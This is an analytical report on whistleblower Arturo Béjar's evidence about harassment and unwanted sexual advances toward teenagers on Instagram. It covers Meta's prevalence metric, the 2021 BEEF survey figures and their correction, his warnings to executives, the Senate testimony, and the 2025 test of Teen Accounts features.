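# Arturo Béjar's disclosures about teen safety at Meta

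## Béjar's work at Facebook and how the company counted harm, 2009 to 2020

Arturo Béjar is a security engineer who ran user protection at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned from 2019 to 2021 to advise Instagram, Facebook's photo- and video-sharing service. In November 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that the company, by then renamed Meta, knew from its own survey how often teenagers on Instagram experienced harassment and unwanted sexual advances, and that its leaders did almost nothing after he warned them in writing. Two years earlier another former employee, Frances Haugen, had given Congress and the press a large collection of internal documents, the Facebook Papers. They covered much besides teenagers, but *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) counts 19 internal studies of teenagers' mental and physical health in Haugen's material, and eight disclosures to the US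 Securities and Exchange Commission. Béjar's narrower complaint concerned how Meta counted harm, and it grew out of his work at Facebook a decade earlier.

### Protect and Care

Béjar worked in security at Yahoo for eleven years before joining Facebook. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, Béjar (2023) describes running the Protect and Care group, which fought attacks on the site, built its security systems and made the tools users used to ask for help. He was also responsible for the child-safety tools. He reported to the chief technology officer and reviewed the group's plans every six months with the executive team, including Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer.

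Around 2011 Béjar began to doubt the company's reporting flow, the series of screens a user goes through to report a post or ask for help. The screens offered categories such as hate speech, violence, nudity and harassment. When Béjar's team read through what people had reported, they found that most users disliked a picture of themselves that someone else had posted, according to *Friends With Benefits*, a 2014 article in Pacific Standard. Banning unflattering photos was impractical, so Facebook helped the people in them ask for their removal. At first it gave users an empty box for the request, and only 20% of those who reached the box wrote and sent a message. When the company supplied some wording, the share rose to 60%, according to *A social media company's social-emotional learning* (Collier, 2013).

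For 13- and 14-year-olds, the group brought in Marc Brackett, Robin Stern and colleagues at Yale University, who studied how children learn to recognise and handle emotions. Their slides are in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, a file of Béjar's papers published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. The Yale team first talked to 50 students aged 13 to 15. The students associated "report" with authority and getting into trouble, and thought "get help" sounded like technical support. So the new flow opened with "This post is a problem" and replaced "harassing me" with phrases like "saying mean things about me". It then asked what the teenager felt and how strongly. Finally, it offered a ready-written message, worded according to the strength of the feeling, to send to the person who had posted the item or to a trusted friend or adult.

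Facebook tested version 2.0 of this flow between September and December 2012. It randomly assigned 402,269 users aged 13 and 14 who filed reports to either the new screens or the old ones, which adults also used.

| What reporters did | Old flow | New flow |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the flow | 77% | 80% |
| Photos: messaged the poster | 14% | 21% |
| Photos: blocked the poster | 2% | 0.1% |
| Photos: reported the content | 3% | 10% |
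| Posts: messaged the poster | 4% | 11% |
| Posts: blocked the poster | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Posts: reported the content | 8% | 15% |

Random assignment on this scale leaves little doubt that the new screens changed what teenagers did, but it is harder to say whether the screens made anyone safer. The Yale team counted the near-disappearance of blocking as a success because it thought blocking was probably a poor way of coping. However, the trial did not measure whether the trouble stopped, and the team listed better follow-up surveys among its next steps. Because the trial compared one whole flow with another, it also cannot separate the effect of the friendlier wording from the effect of which buttons the screens offered.

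Most of the messaging came from mild complaints. Among teenagers who wanted a post removed because they just didn't like what it said, 63% messaged the person who wrote it. Among those who said someone was bothering or bullying them, about 10% did, and 3% wrote to a trusted friend or adult. An earlier, smaller test had looked more promising. Of those who completed a report about a more serious incident, 43% reached out to a trusted adult in the new flow, compared with 19% in the old one. Because the new flow was longer, there had been a worry that teenagers would like it less, but in that test they were neither more nor less satisfied with it than with the old one.

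Béjar told the Senate of a much larger improvement, from 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completing the flow at the beginning to 82% by the end. These figures seem to describe different stages from the trial's 77% and 80%. The 11% comes from an early flow that dealt only with bullying and harassment, and the 82% from a later one with more steps and a wider range of problems. The trial ran the standard screens and version 2.0 side by side in the same four months. In *Meta's highest executives neglected to help prevent sexual harassment of children* (Tsuji, 2025), Béjar explains that teenagers seldom chose "I was bullied or harassed" but would choose an option about someone making fun of them or spreading rumours, which would explain the very low starting point.

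That reading is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the testimony, which does not identify the test behind the 11%, or from the trial slides, which contain no such completion rate. Completion rates also depend heavily on what counts as completing. In the smaller test, the rate for one group of reporters was 96% when the flow forced an answer and 73% when it did not. The randomised comparison is a better measure of the redesign's effect, and it showed a rise in completion of three percentage points.

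Béjar learned from these years that well over 90% of the issues people reported broke no company rule, and that in half of the cases teenagers marked as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to an outsider. When Facebook asked people whose posts others had reported, about 90% said they had meant no harm, 6% said they had known the post might upset someone, and 4% said they had set out to provoke.

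The testimony gives no sample sizes for any of this, and the last figure is based on the accounts of people who had just learned of a complaint against them. The Yale slides include an example of what Béjar meant by harmless-looking content. A 16-year-old boy had labelled as bullying a post that read "I got contacts. No more glasses." The post may have been a joke at his expense, or he may have pressed the wrong button, and a moderator could not tell which from reading it. Another report on the slides was obvious, because a 14-year-old boy had given the same label to a threat to knock him out the next day. Béjar concluded that a company should judge its support tools by asking users whether they got help with what they needed.

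### Counting views and counting people

Facebook's public measure of harm started from the content. In May 2018 the company published its first figures on how well it enforced its rules, and Schultz (2018), in *Hard Questions*, set out the reasoning as Facebook's vice president of analytics. The figure that mattered most was prevalence:

**Prevalence = views of content that breaks the rules ÷ views of all content**

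To estimate prevalence, Facebook draws a sample of content views and has reviewers label the content that breaks its rules. A post that a million people see is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post that one person sees, so the measure gives more weight to widely seen posts. Facebook (2019) compared the method to testing air for pollutants. The comparison is fair up to a point, and prevalence has an advantage over counting removals or user reports because the sample also includes rule-breaking posts that nobody reported and no software detected. Meta still publishes the measure and calls it "our most important metric" in the *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

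Reach starts from the user:

**Reach = users who say they met a problem at least once in the past seven days ÷ all users asked**

Prevalence and reach can differ widely even when both are accurate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11% in late 2025, or about one view in a thousand. At that rate, if 1,000 users each see 1,000 posts in a week, about 1,000 of those views break the rules. Reach is 100% if every user gets one of them, but 1% if ten users get a hundred each. Prevalence is 0.1% in both cases, so it doesn't measure the share of people affected.

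The numerators also differ, because a reviewer applying the company's rules decides what counts toward prevalence, while users decide what counts toward reach. A sneering comment that breaks no rule adds nothing to prevalence, however many people it hurts. Prevalence also doesn't measure how much harm each view does. Schultz's formula for total impact multiplied the number of views by the harm per view, but Schultz conceded that Facebook could not quantify harm per view and had to rank types of harm by judgment. If Béjar was right that more than nine in ten reported problems broke no rule, prevalence was missing most of what users complained about, and the company could lower it for years without addressing those complaints.

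Researchers at the company were already measuring reach through the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, or TRIPS. They asked Facebook and Instagram users about problems such as nudity, hate speech and being the target of bullying. For each problem, they estimated the share of people who had experienced it themselves and the share who had only heard of it happening to others. Those who had experienced a problem also said how bad it was, which gave a partial indication of the harm per view that Schultz could not quantify. According to the survey's internal page, the researchers asked users because the company sometimes defined these problems differently from them. Product teams could also use the answers to check whether people noticed any improvement after a change.

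Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition quoted in Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026). One weakness is that people misremember dates and tend to report an upsetting event from last month as having happened last week. The designers of TRIPS allowed for this by letting users answer "Yes, during the last 7 days", "Yes, but more than 7 days ago" or "No". Only the first answer counted towards reach; the second gave people a way to report older experiences separately. Two users may still mean different things by bullying, but a survey about what people experience is partly meant to capture such differences.

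TRIPS had a more serious limit for Béjar's purposes because it mostly asked users whether they had experienced problems that the company's rules already covered. In a slide deck written in 2021 and later filed in court, Instagram (2024) described TRIPS as focusing on "policy-violating experiences" and noted that people also had bad experiences on Instagram for other reasons.

Facebook's research department had evidence on those other reasons. Its presentation, which circulated in early 2021, included a slide headed "bad experiences are common and frequent". According to Béjar's notes on the file, the slide showed that two in five Facebook users had an experience they considered bad in any given week. Another slide reported that users rated borderline content, meaning posts that come close to breaking a rule, just as harmful as content that did break one. Béjar, who did not work on the presentation,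 dates its data to 2018, though it is unclear from his note whether that date applies to both slides.

Of the two findings, the one about borderline content is more damaging to a policy built on prevalence. The other figure, two in five, is large, but "bad" can include many minor annoyances. If permitted posts hurt as much as forbidden ones, the rules are a poor way to measure harm, however well they work for deciding what to delete. Béjar concluded in his notes that the company "had known for a long time" about this mismatch, and the slides show that at least its researchers had.

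### The return to Instagram

Béjar left in 2015, partly to spend more time with his family, believing the tools were in good order. His daughter then joined Instagram. Béjar testified that from the age of 14, she and her friends repeatedly received unwanted sexual advances and misogynistic comments. She reported some of them, and Béjar told Tsuji that when Instagram replied at all, it said the comment did not break its guidelines. In 2019 he returned as a part-time consultant to Instagram's well-being team, in part to find out why this kept happening.

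According to Béjar, almost all of the earlier work was gone. Teenagers could no longer use the tools that Protect and Care had built for those facing bullying or harassment, and nobody on the new team knew about the work or its lessons. Béjar praises these colleagues, who were finding troubling evidence about young teenagers in their own research. He does not explain in his testimony who removed the tools or why. The Yale flows had run on Facebook, so it is also unclear how much of that work was ever available to Instagram users.

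Béjar wanted to give the company a numerical target. He argued that Meta ran on data and that "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist". Schultz had made a similar argument in 2018 in defence of prevalence, so the disagreement was over which number to use. In November 2020 Béjar and members of the well-being team presented slides to the team's leaders, proposing formal goals for reducing bad experiences as users defined them. They also wanted to track whether people found the planned support tools useful. One slide gave examples of bad experiences that fell into "policy gaps", where no rule applied and the enforcement system had nothing to act on.

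The leaders did not adopt all of it. Béjar later told Tsuji that goals based on the harm people experienced would disappear when senior executives reviewed the plans, though the notes on the documents record that the idea got "some traction". The team received more resources and used them to build the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), the survey that Instagram gave its users in the summer of 2021.

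## The 2021 survey of bad experiences on Instagram

Instagram gave the BEEF survey to a random sample of its users worldwide between June 27 and July 8, 2021. BEEF stands for "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework" in Béjar's papers and the company's slides, but a Wall Street Journal article reposted by Afriday News (2023) expanded it as "Bad Emotional Experience Feedback". The Journal reported that the sample was 238,000 users.

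A sample of that size fits the survey's design. Instagram wanted to detect differences as small as one percentage point between its ordinary users and a "holdout", a group from whom it had withheld the changes its community teams made in the first half of the year. For a problem that a quarter of users report, detecting a difference that small by the usual statistical standards requires nearly 30,000 answers from each group. Each person answered five of the 22 questions, so 238,000 people would give about 54,000 answers to each question, or 27,000 per group if the groups were equal.

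### What Instagram asked

The 22 questions covered the main complaints that the company had gathered from user interviews, reports, app-store reviews and social media. Some repeated questions from TRIPS, the company's older survey. According to the slides from Instagram, the survey worked like this:

1. The system picked five of the 22 issues at random and asked the user about each, offering the same three answers as TRIPS.
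2. If the user had experienced at least one of the five in the past seven days, the system picked one of those at random and asked more about it: where on Instagram it happened, how often, what the user felt and for how long, whether Instagram had been supportive, what the user did next and who was responsible. The last question was the user's age.
3. If the user had experienced none of the five, the system asked for the user's age and moved on to unrelated questions.

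The survey covered issues ranging from grave to trivial. One question was, "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Others were about seeing someone harm themselves, or feeling worse because of other people's posts. The list also included too many advertisements, a crashing app, a lost password and the feeling that not enough people saw one's posts. The question about being bullied was broad, covering threats and damage to one's reputation as well as being disrespected, left out or contacted "in an inappropriate way". A teenager who received a sexual message could reasonably say yes to both that question and the one about unwanted advances, so adding the two results together could count the same person twice.

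51.6% of respondents reported that in the past week they had experienced at least one of the five issues they were asked about. This figure is a poor measure of harm because it would have been higher if everyone had answered all 22 questions, and because it counts a user annoyed by advertisements the same as one who received a threat. The answers to individual questions are more useful.

The follow-up answers cover users of all ages. Among people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 93.8% did not know the sender and only 2.1% knew the sender offline. In 68.6% of cases, the advance came through direct messages or chat. Targets of bullying more often knew the person responsible offline (14.6%), and they were among the users who felt least supported by Instagram. Across all the issues, people most often responded by blocking or muting the account, followed by closing the app.

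### The correction to the teenage figures

Instagram's researchers first gave Béjar results by age that were far too high. In his notes to *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, Béjar explains that these unadjusted figures counted only users who had reported some bad experience that week. He used them in his October 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, then obtained adjusted figures and used those in a later email to Adam Mosseri.

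| Experience in the past seven days | Group | Unadjusted figure | Adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five issues asked about | All users | – | 51.6% (no adjustment needed) |
| At least one of the five issues asked about | Ages 13–15 | – | 54.1% (no adjustment needed) |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | Ages 13–15 | 24.4% | 13% |
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | Ages 13–15 | 39.4% | About 21% (estimate) |
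| Were the target of bullying | Ages 13–15 | 21.8% | About 12% (estimate) |
| Saw hostility towards others | Under 16 | – | 26% |

The two estimates are inferred from the only pair of figures that Béjar gives in full. Dividing 13 by 24.4 gives about 0.53, which implies that about 53% of 13- to 15-year-olds had reported some bad experience. Suppose 1,000 of them answered the question about unwanted advances, and 530 had at least one bad experience of any kind, including 130 who had received an advance. Those 130 are about 24.5% of the 530 but 13% of the 1,000. Multiplying the other two unadjusted figures by 0.53 gives about 21% for negative comparison and 12% for bullying.

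Two pieces of evidence support this. In Instagram's slides, 54.1% of this age group had at least one issue, and rounding alone could account for the difference from 53%. The Journal, which published the email to Mosseri, also reported that more than a fifth of users under 16 had felt worse about themselves, which matches the estimate of 21%. There is no similar evidence to check the 12% for bullying. The factor would also vary a little between questions, because a person asked about a common problem is more likely to report at least one problem.

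Béjar's account of the error does not quite fit the slides. His notes describe a two-part survey in which only people with a bad experience gave their age. If so, every age group would have shown a rate of 100% for at least one issue, and Instagram could not have calculated 54.1%. According to the slides, people who reported nothing also gave their age. Someone probably built the first age table from the follow-up answers alone, though neither source describes how the mistake happened.

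The mistake nearly doubled the figures. In his written testimony to the Senate, Béjar gave the original 24.4% and explained that researchers had revised it to 13%, but he repeated 39.4% and 21.8% without a similar correction. He warns readers about all three figures in his notes on the documents. The 13% is the figure to use, and it still means that about one in eight of the youngest teenagers on Instagram reported an unwanted sexual advance within a single week.

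Claims Journal later reported that 19% of users aged 13 to 15 said in the 2021 survey that they had seen nudity or sexual images they did not want to see. It is unclear from the report whether that figure is adjusted. If it is not, the share of the whole age group would be closer to 10%.

### From a bad experience to a removed post

In the email to Zuckerberg, Béjar wrote that in any week, 51% of Instagram users had a bad or harmful experience, 1% of those people reported it, and 2% of those reports led Instagram to take the content down. At those rates, out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it, and about one would have the content removed.

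The 51% appears to be BEEF's 51.6%, which includes crashes, lost passwords and excessive advertising. Users cannot ask Instagram to remove a problem like a crash, so counting such problems inflates the starting number and makes the reporting rate look lower than it was. Even a large correction would leave the rate low. If half of the 5,100 people had nothing they could report, the 51 reports would come from the other 2,550, and the rate would rise from 1% to 2%. Béjar did not explain in the email where its 1% and 2% figures came from, so they are harder to check than the 51%.

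The chain describes what happened to people who had a bad experience and might have turned to Instagram for help. It also leaves out everything that Instagram's software removed without a report, so it cannot measure how well the company moderated content overall. A removal rate of 2% does not prove that moderators were careless, since Béjar had learned at Facebook that most reported content broke no rule.

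Béjar told Zuckerberg that he did not think more content review was the solution. He gave the example of a comment telling his daughter to "get back to the kitchen" under her post about cars, which upset her but was far from breaking Instagram's rules. He wanted Instagram to find out how much of users' distress came from content its rules permitted, and suggested that measures based on those rules might address only a single-digit percentage of it.

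### How low prevalence can go with high reach

Meta's enforcement reports gave very low prevalence figures, while BEEF found that large shares of users had met a problem. A short calculation shows how far apart the two can be, even if everyone agrees on what counts as a problem. When each view is independent of the others, the chance that a user meets at least one rule-breaking post is:

**Chance of at least one encounter = 1 − (1 − prevalence)^number of views**

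If prevalence is 0.05%, or one view in 2,000, a user who sees 2,000 posts, comments and other items in a week has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.9995^2000) of seeing at least one that breaks the rules. Reach would then be about 63%, even though 99.95% of what people saw was within the rules.

Views on Instagram are not independent, because what people see depends on whom they follow and what the company's software recommends to them. Clustering lowers reach even when prevalence stays at 0.05%. If the rule-breaking views in this example come in runs of ten, each user has 200 chances of seeing a run instead of 2,000 chances of seeing a single post, and reach falls to about 10%. With runs of a hundred, reach falls to about 1%, but each person affected sees a hundred such posts.

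By the same calculation, a reach of 13% with 2,000 independent views a week requires a prevalence of only 0.007%, or seven views in every 100,000. A company could accurately publish that figure while one in eight of its young users received a sexual advance every week. Most such advances arrive in private messages, and a message to one teenager adds at most one view to a total of many billions.

Meta's narrow rules also widened the gap. Media Matters quotes reporting that the rules did not clearly forbid adults from flooding the comments under a teenager's posts with kiss emojis. A girl who received fifty of them might well report an unwanted advance in the BEEF survey.

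### How far the answers can be trusted

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, correctly told the Journal that the survey covered Instagram users worldwide and did not precisely define unwanted advances. Because the survey was global, the 13% figure is not an estimate for American teenagers, whose rate could be higher or lower.

The missing definition matters less than Stone implied. One teenager might count a clumsy compliment and another only a demand for nude photographs, so the survey cannot be used to count crimes or even breaches of Meta's rules. But Béjar cared about how many teenagers received sexual attention they did not want, and the teenager's own judgment is the relevant evidence. In his email to Zuckerberg, he wrote of harassment that "you are the source of truth for that". He was right about whether an advance was unwelcome, but a single yes-or-no question does not record how serious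 it was.

A more awkward problem, which Stone did not raise, is that Instagram had ages for only 67.5% of respondents, because the age question came last and the rest did not finish. People with a bad experience had to answer follow-up questions before they reached it, whereas people without one reached it almost immediately. If the longer route made people give up, the results by age would be missing more of those with bad experiences, and the true rates would be higher than the published ones. However, people with a grievance may have been keener to take part. Users who had already left Instagram because of a bad experience could not answer. These errors would bias the results in different directions, and the large sample does not remove them.

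Respondents may also have misremembered their experiences, though BEEF had the same safeguard against misdated ones as TRIPS. Béjar told the Senate that the monthly rate of unwanted advances must be higher than 13%. That is very likely, but a survey covering only seven days can't establish how much higher. The four-week figure would stay at 13% if the same teenagers received advances every week, and would be about 43% if each week's experiences were independent.

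After Babel's *How To Reduce the Sexual Solicitation of Teens on Instagram* introduces Béjar's essay by multiplying the weekly rate by the number of teenagers and pre-teens who use the app worldwide. That calculation applies a result for 13-to-15-year-olds to children whom the survey did not report on separately.

BEEF could show cause and effect only for Instagram's recent changes, by comparing ordinary users with the holdout. Ordinary users were less likely to report disturbing violent images or difficulty posting, but more likely to report worries about data privacy. The slides list no other significant differences. This comparison cannot show how much of the bullying or sexual harassment would have happened without Instagram. The survey asked people how long their feelings had lasted but did not follow up with them later, so it offers no evidence of lasting injury.

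Meta's broader defence was that surveys of this kind measure something different from prevalence. In a statement quoted by Malwarebytes, the company called them "user perception surveys" and pointed to features it had built as a result. Béjar agrees, and his complaint depends on the difference. He told the Senate that whenever reports of harm appeared, Meta answered by talking about prevalence, as if nothing else were relevant. His argument is stronger, because if each measure captures something the other misses, that is a reason to publish both, and Meta published only prevalence. Mosseri said in his 2025 deposition that the company generally does not share survey results.

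Outside researchers have not repeated BEEF's question about unwanted advances on Instagram in a way that would test the 13% figure. The nearest recent work is British and mostly concerns harmful content. Revealing Reality (2025) surveyed children just before July 25, 2025, when platforms became legally required to protect them from material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a suicide-prevention charity, reported 15% exposure to content showing self-harm in a briefing on that survey. BEEF asked about something similar, but the British figure combines six platforms, including TikTok and Snapchat, so it cannot confirm or contradict a result for Instagram alone.

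Recall surveys are nevertheless standard in this field. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, regularly surveys 8- to 17-year-olds on what harmful content they remember seeing and uses the answers in its policy work under the Online Safety Act.

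## The warnings to executives, the Senate testimony and Meta's response

Frances Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on October 5, 2021, and Mark Zuckerberg shared a note about it the same day. Béjar replied at 9:37 that evening with an email headed "Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences". He copied Sheryl Sandberg, Adam Mosseri and Chris Cox, the chief product officer. He had raised the subject with all three in the previous couple of weeks, according to the email's text in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*. He went over the email with several colleagues, some of them quite senior, before sending it.

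In the email, Béjar wrote that he believed Zuckerberg and the other leaders cared deeply about users, acknowledged that he might be wrong, and said he would welcome any data he had missed.

### What Béjar asked for

His argument started from the difference between prevalence and TRIPS. Béjar praised the work that had brought prevalence down, but repeated his suspicion that the rules covered only a "single digit percentage" of what was harming people. He asked Zuckerberg to fund and prioritise work on three things:

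1. What content was causing bad experiences, and how intense were they?
2. How much of that content broke the rules? In other words, how much of what TRIPS picked up came from content that prevalence did not count?
3. Which visible features would make the community better over time? His examples were feedback to the person who had posted something hurtful, covers over comments, and pinned comments.

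The first two requests show that the single-digit figure was a hypothesis Béjar wanted the company to test. Two years later he was much more definite, telling the Senate that Meta's approach addressed only "a fraction of a percent" of the harm people experienced. The only figure of that size in his evidence is the email's 0.02%, which covers only posts removed after a report.

Béjar used the comment "Get back to the kitchen" to explain why he did not want Instagram to remove more content. His daughter could delete the comment or block the man or boy who wrote it, but he would then do the same on someone else's profile. Béjar wrote that rules lag behind behaviour and that companies that enforce them heavily risk removing too much. He compared enforcement to the police, who are necessary to prevent crime, but said social norms are what make a school or a dinner table feel safe. He wanted Instagram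 to help create those norms by telling people when they had upset someone, beginning with a nudge that assumed they meant well. It would keep its enforcement tools for those who were intentionally malicious.

This plan suits people who comment carelessly, and it has some support from Facebook's earlier finding that about 90% of people whose posts were reported had meant no harm. It is less convincing for sexual advances, because nearly 94% of those in BEEF came from someone the recipient did not know. Norms at a school work partly because people have to face each other the next day, but a stranger with a spare account has little to lose by ignoring a nudge. Feedback could also reveal who had complained, and Béjar acknowledged in his testimony that safety had to be a key design consideration.

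Béjar's daughter said boys kept sending her unsolicited nude pictures because the only thing that happened to them was getting blocked. That is a good argument for some consequence beyond blocking, though that consequence could be a suspension.

### The replies

Béjar sent a second email to Mosseri on October 14, according to a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2023). The email contained the adjusted figures, including 13% for unwanted sexual advances, and was meant to prepare Mosseri for a meeting about the findings.

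The known details of the executives' replies to the first email come from Béjar. He testified that Sandberg expressed sympathy for his daughter but offered no concrete ideas, that Mosseri asked for the meeting, and that Zuckerberg never replied. Béjar could not recall Zuckerberg failing to respond to him before. He did not say in his written testimony whether Cox answered or what Mosseri told him when they met.

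The emails prove that Béjar warned the company's leaders in writing, with figures, but not that the leaders had "chosen not to investigate or address the problems", as he also claimed. He inferred that from their replies and from what he could see of Instagram afterwards. In September 2023, neither he nor the teenagers he knew could find a way for a minor to flag a conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances. His inference is reasonable, because two years is a long time for a company of Meta's size to go without adding such an option. But Béjar had left in 2021 and could not see what executives discussed after that, including whether they considered the option and preferred something else.

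### From subpoena to Senate hearing

In 2023 Béjar received a subpoena to testify under oath about the emails as part of a government investigation. He says the subpoena made him realise that nothing had changed in two years. The Wall Street Journal published his email to Mosseri on November 2. On November 7 he testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, chaired by Richard Blumenthal.

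Some of what Béjar told the senators went beyond his data. He called the unwanted advances on Instagram probably the largest-scale sexual harassment of teenagers ever, and said harmful experiences there occurred at a rate "exponentially greater than the real world". The BEEF survey covered only Instagram, so its data can't be used to compare Instagram with schools, streets or other apps.

Meta's public reply that month consisted of Stone's criticisms of the survey and a statement that such surveys had led the company to build new features. The statement is a fair answer to the charge that Meta did nothing with what users told it, but it does not address Béjar's complaint that the company kept the figures to itself and set no goal for reducing them. In the reply, Meta did not dispute that he had sent the warnings.

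On November 14, three Democratic and three Republican senators wrote to Zuckerberg, asking him to provide by November 30 every reply to Béjar's two emails, every forwarded copy, the executives' discussions of them and a list of any meetings held as a result. They also asked about earlier requests for well-being staff. They wrote that a quarter of young teenagers had reported unwanted sexual advances, although Béjar had told the Senate a week earlier that researchers had revised this figure to 13%.

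Meta did hand over internal emails, which Senator Blumenthal used to question Zuckerberg at a hearing on January 31, 2024, described in *Blumenthal to Meta CEO*, a release from his office. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, who ran global affairs, had written that the company was "being held back by a lack of investment" in well-being and safety. The request was for 45 to 84 engineers. A member of Clegg's staff later wrote that Clegg had emailed Zuckerberg in support, but that the package "lost out to the various other pressures and priorities".

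Blumenthal said that Zuckerberg had rejected the request. The message from Clegg's staff is only second-hand evidence of this, and Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff* (2024) noted that the committee released no reply from Zuckerberg to Clegg's proposals. Blumenthal also compared the cost of 84 engineers, about $50 million, with quarterly earnings of $9.2 billion. That is nearly $600,000 per engineer, which is plausible for a year but not for three months. If $50 million was the yearly cost, a quarter's share would have been about 0.14% of the quarter's earnings.

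The emails Blumenthal quoted show a senior executive asking for staff and the company declining to pay for them. That makes them better evidence of a choice by the company than anything in Béjar's own papers. But they concern a different request, and they don't show what Zuckerberg did with Béjar's warning.

### Béjar's proposals

Béjar wanted regulators to require any social media service with many teenage users to measure those users' experiences and publish the results. He thought companies would not do this unless they were forced to.

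| Proposal | What the company would do | What it would publish |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of harm | Ask a representative sample of teenagers about the past seven days, including whether they received unwanted sexual advances | Results by age, gender, race and location; where in the app it happened; what the teenager did next |
| Survey on getting help | Ask whether teenagers know what to do if something bad happens and find it helpful, and whether their actions make the community safer | Quarterly results, with penalties if fewer than 90% say yes to both questions |
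| Button for unwanted contact | Put an easily found button in direct messages, with optional reasons such as "It's gross" | Figures on its use |
| Support tools | Help teenagers whether or not they file a report, then ask if they got help with their issue | The share who say yes, which should be "a significant majority" |
| Reporting figures | Track what happens at each step of the reporting flow | Each quarter: how many people start, how many drop out at each step, how many submit content for review and how many reports lead to a removal or ban |

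Béjar suggested that companies could even use their earnings calls to report the percentage of teenagers who had received unwanted sexual advances. He did not think the measures would require many more reviewers. When Facebook let teenagers say that someone was simply being annoying, fewer reports needed review.

The 90% target is stricter than it looks because its first question combines knowing what to do with finding it helpful. If 95% of teenagers know what to do and 95% of those find it helpful, only about 90% can say yes, and the target also requires passing the second question. Teenagers who have never had a bad experience may also not know whether the tools are helpful. Béjar did not explain why he chose 90% or give a current figure to show how far Instagram was from it.

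### Whether publication would change anything

Béjar compared his plan to financial reporting. Public companies publish results every quarter, and executives pay close attention to them because investors punish bad ones. He expected embarrassing safety figures to have a similar effect.

Facebook began publishing its enforcement figures, including prevalence, in 2018, and Béjar credited the company with reducing prevalence. This suggests that a company will work to improve a number it has to defend in public, though Facebook also had internal reasons to reduce prevalence, and nobody can separate their effect from that of public pressure. It also shows the danger of choosing the wrong number, since Béjar's complaint was that this progress had missed most of what upset people.

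The comparison with financial results is weaker when it comes to punishing Meta for bad figures. Investors can quickly sell their shares, but a teenager whose friends are all on Instagram cannot leave as easily, and advertisers may not care. Béjar did propose penalties for missing the 90% target, which would put some pressure on Meta even if the public ignored the figures.

Penalties would also give companies a reason to manipulate the figures. Suppose users file 100 reports and Instagram removes content in two cases, a rate of 2%. If Instagram made reporting more tedious and 50 of the people whose reports would have failed gave up, the rate would double to 4% without any more users getting help. Béjar's plan offers some protection against this, because the company would also have to publish how many people gave up at each step. Survey results are harder to protect. A small change in the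 wording, or in who reaches the last question, could move them by several points. They could even get worse for a good reason, if a company taught teenagers to recognise harassment and more of them then reported it.

In his written proposals, Béjar wanted companies to work with outside experts and give them access to data, but he did not ask for anyone independent to check the published figures, as outside auditors do for financial accounts. That looks like a serious gap in light of later allegations. In a 2025 letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, senators described whistleblowers' claims that research reports on Meta's virtual-reality products had sections deleted and outcomes altered to give a better impression. In August 2026, lawyers for the states suing Meta showed a jury a 2023 internal chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting critical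 teen-safety information on its way to Mosseri, MLex (2026) reported. If a company's own executives may receive edited research, the public needs some assurance that the published figures are accurate.

### Teen Accounts and the 2025 test

Meta announced Teen Accounts in September 2024 and said it would enrol all teenagers on Instagram automatically. The accounts are private by default, and teenagers must approve new followers. The accounts also have the strictest settings for messages and sensitive content, a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes a day, and a sleep mode that mutes notifications from 10 pm to 7 am. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the protections.

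The announcement came just before a House committee took up the Kids Online Safety Act, and *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) calls the timing "almost certainly not coincidental". Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, produced the study with Béjar, two campaign groups (Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS), and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. Béjar did a first round of tests in March 2025 and a second with the academic researchers in June and July.

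They started from 53 safety features that Meta listed on its website. Some entries described changes to older tools, and some of the tools no longer existed. The team tested 47, leaving out four that were not mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons. They set up accounts as teenagers, supervising parents, and adults or other teenagers trying to cause harm, then recorded what happened when they used each feature or tried to get round it.

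| Rating | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to get round in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Worked, but with serious limitations | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Worked as described | 8 (17%) |

The study's breakdown of the red ratings is off by one. It lists nine features that seemed to have been discontinued and 20 that were easy to evade, for a total of 29. The error hardly affects the overall result.

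Of the 24 features meant to prevent unwanted contact and bullying, 13 were rated red. In March an adult account could message a teenager who did not follow it, which Meta had said was impossible. Meta appears to have fixed this later, but Instagram still encouraged teenagers to follow adults they didn't know, who could then message them. Almost four years after Béjar's email, teenagers still had no effective way to tell Instagram that a message was an unwanted sexual advance.

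Meta called the study "misleading, dangerously speculative", according to *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*, an article in The Independent. The testers had used one teen account to send another a message urging the recipient to commit suicide, and Instagram's filter for offensive words let it through. One of Meta's objections was that the filter was only meant for message requests, not all messages. This is partly right. In its own summary of Meta's promises, Fairplay says the filter covers comments and message requests, so it did not cover ordinary messages. But the testers also posted an abusive comment, which the filter should have hidden and did not.

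The ratings have other limits. They give a discontinued reminder to take a break the same weight as a failure to keep adults out of teenagers' messages. A tool that a determined teenager can switch off in three minutes may still help the many who never try. The study also repeats the 0.02% from Béjar's email as the share of people with harmful experiences who "get help", although the figure in the email was for removed posts. Béjar had argued for years that removing a post is not the same as helping a person.

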